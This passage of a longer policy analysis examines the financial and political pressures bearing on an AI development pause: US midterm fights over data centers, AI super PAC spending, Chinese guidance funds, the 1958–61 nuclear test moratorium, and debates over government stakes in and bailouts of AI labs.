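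The Strategic Defense Initiative survived by changing its purpose. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its supporters pointed to Iraqi missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War and argued for defenses against smaller attacks. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organization and moved money from space weapons to shorter-range defenses. Its successor, the Missile Defense Agency, still exists, and in 2025 Trump revived the plan to put interceptors in space.

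Congress could shrink missile defense year by year without ending it, whereas a half-built collider was useless. Supporters of missile defense could also point to a rival, and when that rival disappeared they pointed to others. Lindsay's results suggest that beliefs about security mattered more than contracts.

Most of Genesis resembles missile defense because it consists of hundreds of small projects that can change direction. Its planned supercomputers at two national laboratories, in Illinois and Tennessee, are more like the collider. Congress could cancel them and leave the rest of the program running.

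### Plans, funds and provinces in China

China's legislature approves the government's budget each March and has never rejected one, so China has no equivalent of a hostile appropriations vote. The Communist Party's leaders set priorities in five-year plans, and ministries and provinces turn those priorities into more specific targets. The latest plan covers 2026 to 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more than 70 percent of the country to be using AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

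Those targets measure how widely people use AI, so local governments could pursue them with existing models during a pause in training. Other spending is aimed more directly at catching up with the United States. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025.

Provinces and cities have their own investment funds, called guidance funds, which are also meant to attract private money. Together, these funds have much less to spend than their announced sizes suggest. Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy counted 1,741 of them in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of their combined target of 11 trillion.

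Officials may compete for these projects partly to win promotion. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, 2005) found that provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, if their economies grew faster. But *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, 2012) found no such reward for growth among members of the party's Central Committee, for whom education and ties to senior leaders mattered more. Local officials also have other reasons to want an AI project, including jobs, tax revenue and money from Beijing.

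The competition has produced expensive failures. Wuhan backed HSMC, a chipmaker that planned to invest 128 billion yuan but ran out of money in 2020 without producing chips commercially. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that local governments and companies had announced more than 500 AI data centers in two years, and cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. Some centers had the wrong chips or locations for the work customers wanted, so the idle capacity did not mean China had more advanced computing than it needed.

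Beijing has tried to stop the duplication. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to create investment funds just to lure companies from elsewhere. That July, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Reuters reported the same month that the authorities were planning a national network to sell surplus computing power. It also reported that more than 100 data center projects had been canceled in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

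The government was trying to prevent waste, not to make AI safer, but it could use some of the same controls to slow AI development, by withholding approval for data centers or restricting what the funds may buy. Local officials would still have projects to finish and debts to repay, and some might keep building under another name. Under the January 2025 rules, supervisors are also not supposed to judge a fund by the losses of a single project or year. That makes it easier for funds to back risky research, and for local officials to keep paying for a failing project.

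## Elections and voters as pressures on state AI policy

Elected leaders control the budgets that keep AI programs going, and voters can remove those leaders. Voters may blame a government for weaker growth and smaller retirement savings if it slows AI down, or for lost jobs, higher electricity bills and unwanted data centers if it lets AI develop at full speed. The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, tested how much voters care about either set of problems.

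### What a slowdown could cost voters

Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to growth. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He did not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to the previous year's growth, because much of the money went to chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

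The construction jobs are easier to see, but most are temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and that the site would employ about 100 once it was finished. Such workers would quickly lose their jobs if construction halted. They might keep them if labs paused only training, since labs could still use new data centers to serve customers.

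Falling share prices would affect more people. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. The first figure is about right if it includes the full value of every AI-linked company. JPMorgan found in late 2025 that 30 such companies made up about 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500. But companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would keep most of their business if AI progress slowed, so much less than 40 percent of the market's value depends on AI.

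The second figure can't be right. In late 2025 all American shares were worth roughly $70 trillion, and American households had a net worth of about $180 trillion. Forty percent of the market is $28 trillion, which would be less than a sixth of household wealth even if foreigners owned none of it. A third is closer to the share of their wealth that households hold in stocks of all kinds.

The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58 percent of families owned shares, including through retirement accounts, and their median holding was $52,000. A family with that holding would lose about $4,200 if two-fifths of it was in AI-linked companies and those shares fell by 20 percent. Families without shares could suffer too if shareholders spent less. JPMorgan's economists estimated that a year of gains in AI shares had raised consumer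 spending by about $180 billion, or 0.9 percent.

Leaders also get little credit for preparing well enough to avoid a disaster, and pausing AI development for safety is a form of preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

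### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans nevertheless want AI to move more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. The interviews began less than two weeks after Amodei, Altman and Musk had publicly backed a slower pace, so the publicity may have raised these numbers. People who think AI is moving too fast may also be unwilling to give up much to slow it.

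Voters seem less worried than President Trump about losing to China. In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half felt that way about competing with China. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pause in training would not fully address that fear, because employers could keep replacing workers with existing models.

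Voters who wanted slower AI had no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither.

Opposition to data centers is stronger and more specific. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Residents worry about noise, water and above all electricity prices.

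The worry about prices has some basis. PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power plants for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. Elsewhere, new demand can hold prices down by spreading the cost of the grid over more customers. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases.

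### Campaign promises and local votes

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping seven Senate seats and at least 39 House seats, and gained five governorships (Reuters, *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks*, 2026). Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026).

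In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising to halt new data center approvals immediately until the state had protections for water and electricity. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Wisconsin's new governor, David Crowley, first opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Of the 34 winners in governor's races that the Associated Press had called, 32 favored tighter rules on data centers and 12 favored bans or moratoriums.

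These promises concern buildings rather than the pace of research. Some Democrats in Congress also want independent testing of AI systems, which is closer to what the labs' employees asked for. But Trump can veto federal restrictions, and he wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, one-fortieth of the power planned for Stargate UAE.

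*The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), an article for the advocacy group More Perfect Union, reports that 77 percent of the 265,967 votes cast on 47 ballot measures favored restrictions. That averages fewer than 6,000 votes per measure, so most of these places were small, and opponents had probably already organized there. Still, an October poll found that 71 percent of all Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

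### Did data centers decide the election?

*AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 percent of respondents named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible because a voter can have several major concerns but only one that matters most.

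Data centers do not seem to have moved many voters across party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but voted Republican anyway. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Its explanation is that nearly all candidates had turned against data centers, so Democrats could not easily stand out by opposing them.

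Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". That proves little without the same figure for Republicans who won, especially as support for data centers closely follows party. The war in Iran had raised fuel prices, and Trump was unpopular for many other reasons. Republicans would probably have lost heavily even without the data center issue, though it may have decided some closer races.

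### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors paid for much of their campaigning through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is about a fifth of what campaigns spent on television ads mentioning data centers.

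The industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The largest fight between Public First and Leading the Future was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. In the June Democratic primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not obviously friendlier to Leading the Future.

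After that the groups took few risks. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which is summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The most Leading the Future spent in such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

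Groups that mostly back safe candidates can report high win rates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the money in those races came from crypto.

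In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. If Public First's Republicans did badly too, party probably mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. More money might not have changed the results. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that contacting voters had an average persuasive effect of about zero.

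Money can still influence lawmakers who fear becoming the next target. White thinks much of crypto's power in Congress came from that fear, and that the industry's losses have weakened it. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left, enough to threaten a few candidates in the next primaries.

### Why investors feared the result

Governors, legislatures and local officials can delay the data centers that AI companies need to grow. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Wells Fargo estimate that Texas alone has 27 percent of planned American capacity. Analysts at UBS thought pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the capacity due to open in 2028. Two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, the sharpest one-day drop of the autumn fall in AI shares.

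The election cannot explain the whole fall. Investors had already had a full trading day to react to the results, and chip shares were down 20 percent before anyone voted. Dan Ives thought investors had dramatically overreacted, and some of the shares recovered part of their losses the next day.

Trump blamed the Democrats' victory for the fall in share prices and told Americans that it had shrunk their retirement accounts. A family with $52,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost about $2,300 that Thursday. Any government that restricts AI will face the same accusation when shares fall, whether or not the restriction caused the fall.

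### When a majority loses to a smaller group

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large one whose members each have little at stake. In the earlier example, a year-long pause by every lab cost one lab's shareholders $125 billion, leaving aside any reduction in the risk of disaster. Political spending that cut the chance of such a pause by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $125 million to them. Leading the Future started with about $100 million. The roughly 170 million American adults who think AI is moving too fast could match that by giving 60 cents each, but no single 60-cent donation would change the law, so few of them have a reason to give.

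Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whether majorities lose in this way in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Across 1,779 policy questions, they found that wealthy Americans and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. When the two disagreed, the middle class got its way 47 percent of the time.

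Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on questions that few voters follow. In 2026, data centers became a question that many voters follow. People who live near a data center have a lot at stake, as companies do, so they also organize, and in 41 local votes they could decide the matter directly.

Voters can see a data center being built near them, but they can't see a training run, and few would notice a rule that limited one. Broad public support for slowing AI is therefore more likely to produce limits on data center construction than limits on training, unless an accident makes the danger as visible as an electricity bill. Limits on construction could still slow the labs by making compute scarcer. But companies could build elsewhere, labs could keep training on the chips they have, and the rules would not apply to Chinese labs.

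### Leaders who face no competitive election

China's leaders cannot lose an election, but they depend on growth and employment to keep the public's acceptance. They set a growth target every year. When urban youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, the government stopped publishing the figure for several months. Protests can also change policy. In late 2022, demonstrations against strict pandemic controls spread to many cities while the economy was struggling, and within weeks the government dropped most of the controls.

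AI could help Chinese leaders meet their growth targets, but it could also put people out of work. Chinese leaders have less reason than American politicians to fear a fall in AI shares, because Chinese households keep most of their wealth in property and bank deposits. Residents cannot vote to ban a data center, though local opposition sometimes works. In 2007, protests in Xiamen led officials to move a planned chemical plant.

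In the UAE, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and many work for the state. Job losses from AI would fall mainly on foreign workers, who have no vote and usually need a job to stay in the country. The rulers have more to fear from a decline in the oil income that pays for citizens' jobs and benefits, which is one reason they want AI data centers.

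## Why companies and states find it hard to stop for different reasons

Voters can remove a government only every few years, and between elections it can nearly always pay its bills. A lab may have much less time before its money runs out. In the earlier example, OpenAI burned cash at $105 billion a year during a pause and ran out in less than twelve months. The US government ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, so it borrowed $105 billion roughly every three weeks.

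| | Independent lab | State |
|---|---|---|
| When money runs short | Sells shares cheaply, borrows at high rates or goes bankrupt | Taxes, borrows or cuts something else |
| How fast pressure arrives | Within days, if investors or lenders take fright | Usually at the next budget or election, but overnight if a rival acts |
| Who can order a halt | Chief executive, board or controlling owner, and sometimes a government | Head of government, or a legislature that withholds money |
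| What the halt costs that person | Personal wealth and perhaps the job | Blame and perhaps an election |
| How easily work restarts | Quickly, if the staff and chips are still there | Quickly for what it kept ready, slowly for what it dismantled |

Investors can turn on a company suddenly, as they did in October 2026. Firmus, an Australian firm that rents out AI chips, had to drop its planned listing when investors balked at a price of more than 500 times its yearly revenue. Within days, the bonds of CoreWeave, an American company in the same business, fell sharply. According to Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, credit prices soon implied a 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. Such prices tend to overstate the chance of default because investors also want to be paid for taking the risk, but CoreWeave still has to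 borrow at those prices.

A company's leaders also have more of their own money at stake than a president, who usually loses none by halting a public program. If a pause cut Anthropic's share price by 24 percent from the offering price, each founder would lose about $4.8 billion on paper.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai wanted to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies kept losing money without closing. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) says that a firm's budget constraint softens when its spending no longer depends strictly on its earnings, because another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. The help can be a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan. The constraint softens as the firm comes to see a rescue as more likely, so the firm's behavior can change before anyone has paid anything. Firms that expect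 help pay less attention to prices and become less efficient.

Lenders respond to the same expectation. Suppose a lender wants an average return of 5 percent from a lab that has a 10 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and would recover 40 cents on the dollar if it did. If s is the chance that the government would repay the loan in full after a default, the interest rate i has to satisfy:

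(1 − 0.1(1 − s)) × (1 + i) + 0.1(1 − s) × 0.4 = 1.05

The lender charges 12.2 percent interest if it expects no government rescue, 8.4 percent if it sees a 50 percent chance of one, and 5 percent if it is certain of one. On a loan of $40 billion, the amount OpenAI expects to burn in 2027, a 50 percent chance of rescue would save the lab about $1.5 billion a year, even if the government had promised nothing.

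A lab is more likely to spend that cheaper money on keeping up with rivals than on getting through a pause. A government would probably rescue a lab only if it thought the country needed that lab, and one that had paused and fallen behind would have a weaker claim.

A public program is under less financial pressure than a company because it doesn't have to sell anything. Taxpayers can pay for its staff and buildings during a pause that would bankrupt a private lab. But they can also end up funding a program that produces little, as they did with the space weapons in Reagan's missile defense program.

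State funding has limits. American officials may not legally spend more in a year than Congress has appropriated, so an agency's yearly budget is fairly firm even when Congress keeps renewing the program. States can also run out of money. Russia gave up the Soviet space shuttle Buran in 1993, after a single flight, because it could no longer pay for the program.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

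On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from October 31 while it negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union agreed to the talks but not to the suspension, and tested until November 3. Neither country tested again for almost three years. William Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the American tests, wrote a history of the period, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985).

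Eisenhower could start the nuclear testing moratorium with an announcement, but ending it was politically harder because whoever tested first would take the blame. Although he let the American pledge expire at the end of 1959 and declared the country free to resume testing, the United States did not test for another 20 months.

The moratorium's effect on budgets was mixed. Officials were proposing cuts to the weapons budget before the moratorium began. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, later cut its weapons operating funds by about $10 million, though Eisenhower was trying to reduce the whole federal budget. But in mid-1959 the official in charge of weapons work asked to raise the next year's budget for full-scale testing from $17.5 million to $27.5 million, partly to prepare underground sites in case testing resumed.

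The two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, came through the test moratorium well because they had other work. Los Alamos put its test engineers on nuclear rocket engines. Livermore studied how to detect underground explosions and how to dig harbors with nuclear blasts, although it cut its direct testing staff from 350 to about 150. Weapons design also continued, and by the end of the moratorium the laboratories had developed some 30 weapons that they were eager to test, according to Time's *The Atom*.

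The organizations around the laboratories did much worse. The Army had about 1,000 people at the Pacific test site on Eniwetok at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later. The Air Force's weapons center was down to 14 people by 1961. In August 1959 the military disbanded the group that had organized the scientific side of the Pacific tests for a decade. Ogle thought this was possibly the most damaging step, because nobody was left to combine the scientists' requests into one workable plan.

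The United States meant to be able to resume testing in Nevada within 90 days. Ogle's account suggests that real work preserved skills better than planning did. For example, the pilots who collected samples from radioactive clouds stayed in practice by flying through the exhaust of the rocket-engine tests. Secrecy hindered other preparations. In the summer of 1961, officials still would not let Los Alamos drill the deep holes it wanted, because they feared that journalists would notice new construction and embarrass the negotiators. They had paid for tunnels, which Ogle considered the wrong choice for developing weapons.

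The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, and carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest ever. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5. "What choice did we have?" he asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. The first American test followed on September 15. To meet that date, officials told the laboratories that the schedule mattered more than what they learned from the test, an approach that senior staff at Los Alamos had called "insane".

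The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, partly because its Pacific testing organization had been dismantled and partly because Kennedy had political reasons to wait. A longer halt may make resuming harder. Steeves writes in *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* that after nearly thirty years without a test, it was unclear how quickly the United States could resume, or whether it could at all.

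*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how pressure for new nuclear tests built up in both the United States and the Soviet Union during the moratorium. A shortage of money was not the reason the moratorium ended. The pressure to test also shaped the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

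An AI lab would find such a halt harder to bear than Los Alamos did. Its customers could leave, and its researchers could join a rival within weeks, whereas Los Alamos had no customers and its physicists could not take their skills to a Soviet laboratory. But an AI lab can save a half-trained model and resume from the same point, so if it kept its staff and computers, it could restart much faster than the Pacific tests did.

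### Governments as customers and shareholders

Companies and states have come to depend on each other, so they share some of these pressures. Governments buy AI from the labs and can use their purchases to press for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The US government has also started to buy stakes in technology firms. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it money that Intel was already due to receive in grants. The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

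In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in the leading AI companies and that such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Anthropic was not taking part, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). A month later Altman was reportedly suggesting that every leading AI company give the government 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). By October Trump was still undecided, telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

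At early December valuations, a 5 percent government stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $132 billion. If only one lab paused, the government might lose little, because it would also own shares in the other. If every lab paused for a year and valuations fell by 10 percent, as in the earlier example, it would lose about $13 billion, which is less than it spends in a day. The shares alone would therefore give it little financial reason to oppose a pause. It has more to fear from a crash in AI shares, which would reduce tax revenue and voters' savings.

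### What OpenAI said about a backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, she said a federal guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let the company borrow more against the same assets. In the lending example, such a guarantee would raise s to 1. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her use of the word had "muddied the point".

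David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and added that if one company failed, others would take its place (Tangermann, in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Altman wrote on November 6 that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, but Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that the company had recently asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centers. On November 7, officials repeated that the government would not provide a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

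A government that rules out a rescue in good times can still grant one in a crisis. Later that month Sacks himself warned that the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI investment, a remark campaigners quote in The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that companies were borrowing so much that the government would have to save them to protect the economy (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In January 2026 she accused OpenAI of keeping its profits private while looking for ways to make the public pay for failure (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

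Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That describes most startups well, but few startups have owed suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI failed, it would also hurt the companies that had borrowed to build its data centers.

On October 28, 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a resolution against rescuing AI companies or the financial firms exposed to them. Insolvent companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and any public help would go to workers, households and retirement savings. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House. The resolution would be nonbinding, as Luckey (2026) points out in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, so lenders have only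 a little more reason to expect no rescue.

Critics say that a rescue is already under way in less visible forms. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or guarantees its debts, while a covert one helps it through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competitors. They count three recent measures as covert bailouts:

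- In August, securities regulators exempted some data center debt from rules on packaging and selling loans.
- On November 12, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- The same month, the Senate passed a bill that would speed up energy projects and data centers. The House has not yet voted on it.

These measures help the industry, but only some soften a budget constraint in Kornai's sense. A faster building permit doesn't help a lab pay its bills when revenue falls short. The change to the debt rules comes closer, since it makes borrowing easier. The limits on liability may matter most for restraint, because a lab has less reason to hold back its AI agents if it wouldn't have to pay for the damage they cause.

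### Are companies easier to stop than states?

Companies are in one sense easier to stop than states, because lenders and investors can force a lab to stop by refusing it more money, whereas costs seldom force a state to stop. But investors cut off a lab when they stop expecting a profit, which may have nothing to do with how dangerous its models are. A lab with a dangerous model that sold well would have no trouble raising money.

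Bankruptcy might not stop the work either. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts. Under Chapter 7 it sells its assets, and a rival could buy the chips and models and hire the researchers. Sacks argued against a bailout by saying that others would take a failed company's place. If he is right, one lab's failure might hardly slow the field.

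A rescue could give the government more control over a lab. In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors, forced out the chief executive and took 61 percent of the company. A government that rescued a lab on similar terms could order a pause, but it could just as easily demand faster progress to get its money back or stay ahead of China.

A state can withstand a voluntary halt more easily than a company can, as the nuclear test moratorium showed. But no lender could have forced Eisenhower to stop testing, and nobody could make the Soviet Union keep to the moratorium once its leaders wanted to test.

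A government can force a company to stop. The United States, for example, made Anthropic withdraw two models that the company wanted to keep selling. No authority can force the United States or China to stop, so each would have to choose to do so.
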